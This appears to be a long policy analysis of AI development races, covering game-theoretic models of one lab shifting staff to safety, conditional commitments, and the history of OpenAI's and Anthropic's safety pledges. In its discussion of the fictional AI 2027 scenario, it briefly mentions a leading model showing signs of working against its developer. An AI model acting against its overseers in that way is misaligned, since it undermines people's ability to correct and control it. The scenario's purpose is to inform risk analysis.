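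Recent work mostly agrees with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of adding rivals. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts the firms from safety towards speed. Past a certain number, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off, much as both builders do at D = 200 above. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that choose how much of their compute to spend on capability research. In his illustrative figures, each lab spends 11% when there are two labs, 50% when there are three and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four. If each new lab instead adds a fixed danger of its own, these shares can fall as labs join, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

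### How much one careful developer changes

The models disagree most about what one developer's caution achieves. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's safety. A team that raises its safety level makes the world safer if it still wins, but if it loses, it has only helped a less careful team win. The LessWrong essay makes the same assumption, so pausing alone never reduces the risk and there is no equivalent of the range above D = 400, except when disaster is certain. According to the essay, this changes if a loser's AI can also cause the disaster.

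The assumption that only the winner's safety matters is hard to defend for today's developers, since an accident at any of them could be serious, whoever is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous the more the eventual loser affects safety, because safety becomes a public good that each side hopes the other will provide.

Gan models how much one lab can reduce risk by cutting its capability research. Three labs start by devoting half their compute to this research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts its share almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If a common rule held all three to the same tiny share, the risk would fall to 6%, so the lone lab achieves 27% of the reduction that the rule would. With a milder cut, to 10% of compute, the risk falls to 68% if one lab acts alone and 52% under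 a common rule.

An 18-point reduction from one lab's decision is still large, and a lab that feared disaster enough might think the sacrifice worthwhile. But the figures depend on an assumed starting risk of 75%, and whether rivals slow down depends on how large the prize is compared with what every lab keeps anyway. The restrained lab also gives its spare compute to customers while its safety effort stays fixed, so the model covers slowing down rather than redeployment. A lab that put the compute into safety research might achieve more.

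In Han and colleagues' *To regulate or not* (2019), careful participants spend more and advance slowly, while careless ones advance faster but risk a disaster that harms only themselves. If the faster company always takes the whole prize and precautions cost little, a company facing a careful rival does better by cutting corners as long as its risk of disaster is below 50%, because being equally careful would give it only an even chance of winning. A developer that raises its safety effort in this model at least protects itself. The model fits a ruinous product failure better than a loss of control that harms everyone.

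Safety work can also change how fast labs race. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety share rises from 5% to 25% of compute, the labs respond by raising research to 75%, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. If safety research becomes more productive instead, faster racing cancels 26–34% of the benefit. Economists call this risk compensation. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that it can cancel the whole benefit or even make matters worse, because a somewhat safer technology tempts states to deploy versions they would otherwise have avoided. For a developer that publishes what its redeployed staff discover, compensation seems more likely to be partial, leaving most of the benefit intact.

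In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager find that subsidies for safety-conscious developers do not reliably improve safety unless those developers care much more about it than their competitors do.

### A long lead and a close race

A developer that is far ahead gives up much less by shifting alone. The two-player game can be changed so that the leader would take 90 of the prize if both developers chose alike, and 80 if it alone shifted. Against a rival that builds, the leader then gets 60 − 0.25D by shifting and 63 − 0.3D by building, so shifting alone is the better choice once D exceeds 60, instead of 400.

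Armstrong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when every team knows every other team's capability. The leading team's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity between teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, it gives up its whole lead for safety but no more, which is close to Amodei's limit on slowing down. At half that enmity, it can choose twice as much safety, because its rival would rather let a careful leader win than take the risks needed to overtake it.

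*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies the idea to a leading country and a follower deciding whether to adopt a moratorium. In its model, each side's chance of winning depends on the size of the lead, the uncertainty of the technology and the speed gained by racing. With uncertainty set at 0.15 and the paper's own value for that speed, a country that pauses while an equal rival races lowers its chance of winning from 50% to 27%. If the country has a lead of 0.45, three times the uncertainty, pausing lowers its chance only from 95% to 88%.

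The follower's position and hostility also matter. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, a follower with little hope of winning does not gamble on cutting corners. The most dangerous follower is hostile and not too far behind, because cutting corners gives it a real chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A leader that slows down a little may therefore make such a rival less reckless, but one that slows down a lot may give a hopeless follower a reason to cut corners. Leads among American developers are short and unstable, so these developers resemble the equal players of the first game much more than the comfortable leader.

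There is some evidence that people behave as the theory predicts, though it comes from volunteers in an experiment, who are a poor stand-in for a company's board. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had participants play a repeated race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) explains that a safe choice cost money and moved a player one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and raised the risk of a private setback. Players responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often.

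### Repeated play and conditional commitments

Developers make staffing decisions repeatedly and can respond to what a rival did last time. Suppose they play the two-player game every quarter with D = 50, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. Each follows a "grim trigger" strategy, shifting staff to safety as long as the other always has and building forever after the first breach. A developer that breaks the arrangement gains 7.5 for one quarter and loses 20 in every later one. The threat deters a breach if each developer values the next quarter at least 27% as much as the present one. The possibility that a disaster ends the game barely changes this threshold. If a breach takes two quarters to detect, the threshold rises to 52%, and if it takes six, to 81%.

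Most companies would pass these tests easily if they expect the competition to continue. If they think it will soon end with one permanent winner, they have little future cooperation to protect. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, nobody shifts staff to safety in the last quarter, so developers lose nothing by building in the quarter before, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier quarter. An assurance game doesn't have this problem, since a developer that expects its rival to shift wants to shift even in the last round.

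*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate that neither controls. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. The hazard is roughly the rate at which disaster strikes a race that has outrun safety, and it falls into three ranges much like those in the simple game. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, and safety advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing together cannot last. From there up to (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can last. Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing cannot last.

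Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. With α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 when safety advances at half of top speed, and 0.25 and 0.5 when it advances at three-quarters. This result is more hopeful than risk compensation, because if redeployed staff speed up safety research, they may also make cooperation easier to sustain. However, firms in this model cannot choose to redeploy staff in this way.

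In the same model, whether slowing down pays off depends on the rival's response. In one example from the middle range, the leader slows down and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then slows too, both stay safe, but if it keeps racing, the leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed. A grim trigger, under which each firm races permanently once the other does, can keep both firms at the slower pace whenever both prefer that to racing each other, at least while the danger is moderate. The arrangement is brittle, though, because one misread signal would start a permanent race.

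A conditional commitment is a promise to shift staff to safety if the rival does. In an assurance game, the developer gives up nothing if the rival refuses, and the promise is believable because the developer would not want to break it once the rival has shifted. In a prisoner's dilemma, the developer would gain by breaking the promise, so the promise needs a penalty or other enforcement. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that commitment devices can improve welfare in some circumstances.

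Even in an assurance game, two developers may both wait forever if each promises to shift only after the other does. One solution is for one of them to shift first. At D = 200, a developer that shifts first gets 25 if its rival follows and −35 if the rival does not, compared with −25 if both keep building. Shifting first is therefore worthwhile if the chance of being followed is better than one in six. But the rival has to be able to see the shift, and transfers of staff or compute are hard to see from outside.

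*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can stop developing AI but cannot start again. If each is slow to detect that the other has stopped, a firm that stops loses ground for too long before its rival responds, and racing until disaster can become self-sustaining. Each firm may also suspect the other of being a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race to ruin. If trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because waiting for proof that the rival has stopped becomes a better choice than stopping first. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough.

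In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden models make pacing hard to sustain. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead before anyone can react, so in the middle range pacing lasts only if the delay between internal progress and public knowledge is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening that delay with embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access to a developer.

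### Staff, customers and useful safety work

Most race models treat a developer as a single player that falls behind when it is careful. They leave out staff who can quit, customers who may prefer a safer product, and safety work that also makes models more capable. In the two-player game, each of these changes how the developers split the prize when only one shifts staff to safety.

| Builder's share / shifter's share | Shifting pays if the rival shifts | Shifting pays even alone |
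|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | D above 150 | D above 550 |
| 80 / 20 | D above 100 | D above 400 |
| 70 / 30 | D above 50 | D above 250 |
| 60 / 40 | Any D above 0 | D above 100 |

The game moves towards the top row if reassigned researchers leave for the rival, and towards the bottom row if the developer attracts recruits and customers. A full pause would normally belong in a higher row than a partial move of staff, though it would also change the risks.

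Some models include customers. Han and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) gives careless developers some chance of being exposed, after which nobody adopts their products and they earn nothing for that round. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager use the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe. Buyers of chatbots and coding tools, however, can judge speed and quality in an afternoon but have no easy way to judge the chance of a catastrophe.

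Safety work that improves the product could change the game most. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that safer designs will somewhat reduce performance in many cases, but gives the example of models that reason step by step in text, which perform better and are easier to oversee. If shifting staff to safety left the prize split 50/50, the shift would benefit the developer at any D, even zero, because a smaller chance of disaster makes the prize safer. Repairing faulty training environments may come close to meeting that condition, but monitoring and security probably do not.

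## Arguments for and against one developer moving first

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow the automation of AI research unilaterally. The employees who signed the letter in July included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Few people deny that this pressure exists, but there is disagreement about whether a developer should slow down anyway.

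### Spending a lead on safety

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research sorts four plans by how much political will they need. Plan A needs a strong international agreement to slow down. Plan B needs a US government that makes buying time for American companies a national security priority. Plan C needs only a leading developer willing to spend much of its lead on making its models safe. In Plan D, the leading developer is unwilling, and a small group of concerned employees does what it can.

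Acting alone is a fallback for when governments do little. Greenblatt assumes a lead of roughly two to nine months, which a company could use to move staff, move compute or stop work. Under the simple model, moving half the capabilities staff for six months would use up about 1.5 months, slightly less than the shortest lead he assumes. He measures the lead against companies less willing to spend time on safety, so an equally careful rival close behind does not reduce it. The plan fails if a careless rival is level with the leader.

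*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) imagines a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, that finds signs its best model is working against it while a Chinese rival is two months behind. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts the model down, returns to older ones and brings in several dozen outside researchers, which quintuples its alignment expertise. The story does not mention moving capabilities staff, and by then AI systems do most of the capabilities research. A real company at that stage would have to shift compute for a staff transfer to make much difference. OpenBrain's safer model speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for the one it gave up, and the company loses its lead within about two months.

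The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, is a weak precedent for one developer acting alone. OpenBrain's leaders first hesitate, partly because a unilateral pause could hand the lead to China. They slow down only after a leak, a public outcry and a 6–4 vote by a committee that includes government officials. The President then shuts down the projects of five trailing American companies and has most of their compute sold to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. *AI 2027* adds that the ending is not a recommendation. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, later proposed a plan that no single company could carry out. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes the plan as delaying superintelligence (AI far better than people at every intellectual task) until 2040, partly by spreading power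 across more companies and countries.

### Setting an example

Amodei gives a more ambitious reason to go first, which is to get rivals to follow. In his "Race to the Top," a developer shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for recruits, and sometimes for customers and good press, pushes rivals to copy it. He means this rather than a race to build safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down.

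Moving first can work if rivals can see the practice, can copy it without giving up much, and lose something by refusing. Embedded evaluators come close to meeting all three conditions. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them whatever its rivals did, but said that limits on the rate of AI progress would need coordination. By November he could point to a White House accord that advocated similar steps across the industry, though government backing makes it hard to tell whether one company's example would have been enough.

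Moving half the capabilities researchers to safety takes a lot of resources, is barely visible to outsiders, and lets rivals that don't copy it gain ground. The race-to-the-top argument, that rivals will copy a developer's safety practices, therefore supports visible measures that take few resources. It gives little reason for a large redeployment unless the redeployed staff produce something that rivals want.

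Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which encourages others to do both. Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. But he says it still works to some extent from behind, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason not to insist on first place. This also supports shifting staff to safety, because a developer that keeps most of its influence in second place has less to lose by slowing down.

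### Publishing what the safety teams learn

A developer that moves first could make every model safer by paying for safety research and publishing the methods, since rivals can use them even if they refuse to slow down. This argument assumes that the rivals who most need the methods will adopt them.

One developer's safety research may not make its rivals safer. If a new safeguard slows development, careful developers will adopt it and fall behind careless ones that ignore it. If a method also makes training work better, everyone will adopt it, but it may then help careless developers go faster and speed up the race.

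A developer can limit how much its safety research helps rivals build more capable models by choosing what to publish. A detector for dangerous behavior, an account of how an accident happened or a better way to isolate test machines would do little to make a rival's next model more capable. The choice is harder for better training methods, because withholding them protects the developer's lead but leaves other companies' models less safe.

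### Keeping worried researchers

Andrew Freedman's argument that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without its August pause is hard to check. Axios listed four people who had recently left: the head of ethics, the head of safety systems, a former head of mission alignment and a former leader of safety teams. These departures make his argument plausible, but they don't show that a pause would have kept anyone from leaving.

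By the cost model's rough estimate, the half-staff shift would have to prevent the lasting loss of about one in seven capabilities researchers to recover its cost within two years through retention alone. That is a large share, although keeping a few irreplaceable people might be worth as much. Some capabilities researchers might also leave to avoid being reassigned.

Rivals must see the shift for it to set an example, but it can help retain employees even if rivals don't. Employees know whether colleagues and compute have really moved, so a quiet transfer could reassure them as much as a public pause would. They would also notice if the transfer ended early. Freedman said that market pressure would partly determine how long OpenAI's efforts lasted.

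### Sacks's challenge

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told Anthropic and OpenAI in September to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for them to "agree not to build it" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told them to stop seeking an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel" and to stop asking for a government approval process. In his view, product liability and market pressure already discipline them.

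Sacks is right that a company does not need permission to slow itself down, since competition law mainly covers agreements between rivals. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that shifts staff to safety alone loses by it, even if the law allows the move. Sacks also told the two chief executives in reply that they are the frontier. That would matter most if they slowed down together and nobody else was close. A chief executive deciding alone still has to worry about the other.

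Liability is only a partial solution. A company pays after the harm has happened and cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages is weakest for the largest disasters. This is one reason Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability is not enough on its own.

The challenge is stronger against developers that wait for others before taking steps they could manage alone. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" in a way that outsiders could verify. That condition is reasonable for a long pause, but a developer with a two-month lead could move a few dozen people to safety work without it.

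### Would a worse developer take its place?

The most common argument against moving first, the replacement argument, is that if a careful developer slows down, a less careful one will take the lead, which may leave the world in more danger than before. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American developers and policymakers fear slowing down would give China the lead. Anthropic used similar reasoning in 2026 when it loosened its promise to hold back.

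The argument against moving first holds only if a rival is close behind, less careful and unlikely to be influenced by the first developer's example. Chinese developers may meet the last two conditions, but they are roughly three to seven months behind, so a shift that delays the first developer by 1.5 months would not let them overtake it. OpenAI and Anthropic are close enough to overtake each other, but it is hard to say which is more careful. In August, OpenAI paused some work, while Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. They may also be influenced by each other's example, since Sam Altman responded favorably to Amodei's September essay.

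Meta may be the American rival most likely to keep building if another developer shifts staff to safety. In *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) writes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, does not want to take part in a joint slowdown. But Meta might still respond to a safety practice that was winning over customers or recruits, and it may not be close enough to take the lead.

Developers also have a reason to overrate their own caution. If each thinks its rivals are more reckless, all of them will use the replacement argument to keep building, and they cannot all be right. A developer that relies on this argument should be able to name the rival and say what that rival does worse.

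Even when all three premises hold, the size of the shift matters. In the table's example, the developer starts in the lead with a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If a rival took the lead, its chance would be 30% if it were careless and 20% if it were as careful as the developer. The figures assume that only the eventual leader can cause a disaster, and that the first staff moved to safety fix the worst faults, so each further cut in risk takes more effort.

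| | Risk if the developer stays ahead | Chance it loses the lead | Total risk, careless rival | Total risk, equally careful rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| A tenth of the staff for three months | 17% | 5% | 17.7% | 17.2% |
| Half the staff for six months | 15% | 30% | 19.5% | 16.5% |
| A full pause for a year | 10% | 90% | 28% | 19% |

Against a careless rival, the year-long pause does more harm than good and the half-staff shift barely helps. The shift reduces total risk only if the developer's chance of losing the lead is below one in three. If the developer's example lowered the rival's risk from 30% to 25%, that threshold would rise to one in two. Against an equally careful rival, all three options reduce the risk.

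### What else the developer could lose

A developer that falls behind can lose revenue, which it needs to pay for compute and researchers. It can also lose influence, because governments have more reason to listen to the company with the strongest model. *AI 2027* includes a partial exception, in which the leaders of the trailing companies bargain for a place in the government-backed project. A company would probably keep its influence if it moved a tenth of its staff for three months, but it might lose it if it stopped building for a year.

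One developer's sacrifice may also achieve little. In Gan's model, restraint by one lab reduced risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule would. But this objection compares acting alone with a joint effort that may not be available.

### Whether slowing down is good business

Some critics think talk of slowing down mainly helps the company in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which Karpf describes as winning the race. For example, the proposals would require competitors to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf adds that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

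Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" (Fortune, 2026). His reply doesn't fully answer Karpf, because a rule that slows every frontier company can still leave the leader ahead.

The charge that a company is protecting its own position applies much better to industry-wide rules than to a unilateral shift. A company with that aim would be unlikely to start by taking researchers off its next model while its rivals kept building. But a company could claim credit for a shift that mostly relabeled existing work, and outsiders would struggle to tell. Its claim would be more believable if it published how many people it had moved, from which teams, for how long, and with how much compute.

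### Why a small, early shift is easier to defend

Moving a tenth of the capabilities staff to safety for three months would delay progress by about four days in the simple cost model. Even if the true delay were several times longer, a rival would have to be almost level to take the lead. The developer could also reverse the move within weeks if a rival suddenly pulled ahead. A developer that paused for a year, by contrast, might lose its lead before learning whether any rival would pause too.

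The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* makes a serious argument for waiting. When a leading company has to act without much government help, it can probably keep overall risk lowest by accepting some danger early and saving more of its time for the later work of making sure that people can safely hand important tasks over to AI systems. The roadmap allows for slowing down differently if methods of controlling AI stop working sooner, or if the company has a large lead.

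Amodei thinks a slowdown would already be useful. He writes that it made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behavior that worries researchers, but that current models offer a great deal to study. A small shift can satisfy both views, since it leaves nearly all of the lead for later. It also gives capabilities researchers time to learn safety work, which can take months, so more of them are ready if the company has to make a larger shift.

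The main danger is that the small shift becomes a substitute for the larger one. A tenth of the staff may be enough to repair faulty training environments but not to solve a basic problem with a model's goals. A developer could guard against this by deciding in advance which test results or incidents would make it move more people, and by giving its safety teams enough compute to look for them.

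## Earlier promises to reserve resources for safety or to hold back

Between 2018 and 2023, OpenAI promised to stop competing under certain conditions and to set aside computing power for safety, and Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. What happened to these promises is some evidence of whether one company's commitment lasts once its rivals are close.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

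In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

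On paper, OpenAI's promise goes further than any pause, because OpenAI would stop competing and put its staff to work for a careful rival that was ahead. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, this amounts to promising almost no enmity towards that rival, meaning that OpenAI would hardly mind if it won. Lower enmity makes every team in the model safer.

Nobody outside OpenAI could enforce its Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival that shared its values and was close to building AGI. OpenAI would judge whether a rival met those conditions, and it left the details to "case-by-case agreements". The promise also doesn't cover several developers being about equally close, which is roughly the situation in the United States now. OpenAI wrote in the same Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, which is a reason to keep competing.

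In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the clause among the ways the organization had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026, Sam Altman published a new set of principles without it. Desmarais (2026) reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor.

That may go too far, because the new principles do not withdraw the Charter, and OpenAI kept it on its website with the clause intact. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before proceeding. He names no trigger for this, and he describes a joint effort rather than one company standing aside. He also promises to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he does not say whether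 the 2018 promise still holds, and OpenAI has so far not stood aside for anyone.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike. The company promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

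The promise was for 20% over four years, but there was no agreed way to calculate it. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one source who said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year at first and most of the computing power at the end. The percentage also applied only to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. For illustration, if OpenAI's capacity doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 20% of the total in the first year and 2.5% in the fourth. If the team got 5% a year instead, its share would fall from 5% to 0.6%.

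About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. Its compute came from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely turned down its requests for more between budgets. The team published some research, including an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

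The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Less than one year of the four-year pledge had passed, so on the most generous reading OpenAI could still have delivered most of the compute later, though the team it had promised the compute to no longer existed.

It is less clear that competition caused the compute shortage. Leike's complaint about products suggests it did, but most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and lost his influence after Altman returned. One source said the problems had been there from the start. The executives who refused the team's requests worked for the company that had made the promise, and the team could not appeal to anyone outside management. A team in that position could lose its compute through office politics even if OpenAI had no rivals.

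### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a much more detailed promise in September 2023, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled loosely on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level matched a set of dangerous abilities with the safeguards they required. ASL-3, for example, covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves. Anthropic wrote that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards did not meet the requirements for a model's level.

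Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more chips. The tests were meant to give a warning before a model became dangerous. If a model reached the warning level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training while it investigated. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

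At this stage, Anthropic rejected the idea that other companies' dangerous models would justify dangerous models of its own. It allowed itself to loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state being close to causing a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

Anthropic was responsible for enforcing its own policy. Its Responsible Scaling Officer reported to the board every quarter, and the board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

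The policy set dates and procedures, so people could tell when Anthropic failed to follow them. In its public log of the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several shortfalls that it admitted in October 2024. One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much less safe, and it lengthened the interval between rounds of tests to six months to avoid rushing them. These failures were small, but OpenAI's 20% pledge was too vague for anyone to detect a similar delay.

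The policy also changed what Anthropic did. Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and later wrote that it had managed this alone at reasonable cost. It had expected the security measures to need roughly 5–10% of its employees. Also in May 2025, though, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, and outsiders had no way to make it decide otherwise. It explained that the threats it expected from such models did not depend much on the few employees able to steal one.

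### Exceptions for careless rivals

Anthropic had already added an exception to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in October 2024, in a footnote shown in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. If another developer reached a dangerous capability level without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

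By April 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar clauses. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets it relax its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. OpenAI must first confirm this and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a looser clause. It presents its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and Google DeepMind may decide whether to adopt them based on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

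OpenAI's version is the most demanding of the three. Anthropic's footnote could apply before the rival had finished its model, and Google DeepMind set no particular event or test. But staying more protective than a rival means little if the rival has hardly any safeguards, so OpenAI's condition about overall risk matters more, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. A company that has an exit may not use it. In August 2026, OpenAI used the same framework to justify holding back.

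These clauses are conditional commitments, but they mostly allow a developer to do less on safety if its rivals are careless, without committing it to do more if they are careful.

### The 2026 rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits it to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, one that could roughly double the pace of AI progress from 2018 to 2024.

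One is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. The other is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a rival merely has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

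These conditions follow the logic of the race models, in which a long lead or careful rivals make it easier to slow down. But Anthropic has not promised to delay at all if three developers are level and one of them is careless, which is close to the situation that worries people most. Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic has reversed its starting point. It used to start with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. For future models, it now starts with weaker safeguards and adds to them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

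Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was the replacement argument, which holds that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

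Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its biology tests could no longer rule out serious risk but did not prove it either, and longer laboratory studies finished after stronger models had come out. The US government had shown little interest in safety rules. RAND, a research organization, described some of the security Anthropic might have needed at higher levels as "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that if reaching a threshold triggers a costly pause, a company has a reason not to admit reaching it.

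Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before any pause had begun, because it expected that competition would make the promise too damaging to keep. For anyone hoping to rely on such promises, this is arguably worse than if Anthropic had abandoned a pause already under way, because it shows that a developer can drop a promise before the conditions for acting on it are met.

### The critics' reply

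Many of the objections in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* were about trust. One commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the company had bound itself to the policy. Another said people had made career decisions because of it. A third objection was that a company that can change its commitment at any time has not really committed to anything.

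The commenters were responding to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which Holden Karnofsky posted the same day as the new policy. Karnofsky led the rewrite at Anthropic and had expected some people to be upset. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise its commitments, and had always warned that it might do so if rivals did not make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought the commitments were binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. He is right that Anthropic could revise them, but the 2023 version included an exception only for an extreme emergency. Anthropic added the much broader exception for rivals a year later, so someone who relied on the original text had good reason to feel misled.

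Karnofsky also argued in the comments that he had always expected such policies to work by leading to regulation, and not mainly through voluntary pauses. This fairly describes his own writing, some of which recommended escape clauses, but it does not show what other employees told people.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the new policy has no hard commitments left, because Anthropic decides for itself what counts as a good argument. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, and they still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. They note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards and now has to publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

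Anthropic has since moved slightly back towards its old position. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. By version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in July, Anthropic had added that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases the policy did not cover. This signals its intentions but is not a definite commitment that a rival could rely on.

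### What the promises lacked

| Promise | What it reserved | Measurable quantity | Date | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Restraint, and help for a rival | Only an example of a trigger | None | None |
| Superalignment, 2023 | Compute | 20%, with no agreed way to count it | Four years, with no yearly schedule | None |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Restraint | Test results | Tests every three months | Consultation with the trust |
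| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Restraint, in fewer cases | None for the size of a lead | Risk reports every three to six months | Outside review in some cases |

None of these promises had all three of a clear quantity, a deadline and an outsider with the power to object. Anthropic's 2023 policy came closest, and it also has the best record, since it produced real safeguards and a list of admitted failures. Outside checks have improved a little. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. But the reviewers can only publish their criticisms, not stop a training run.

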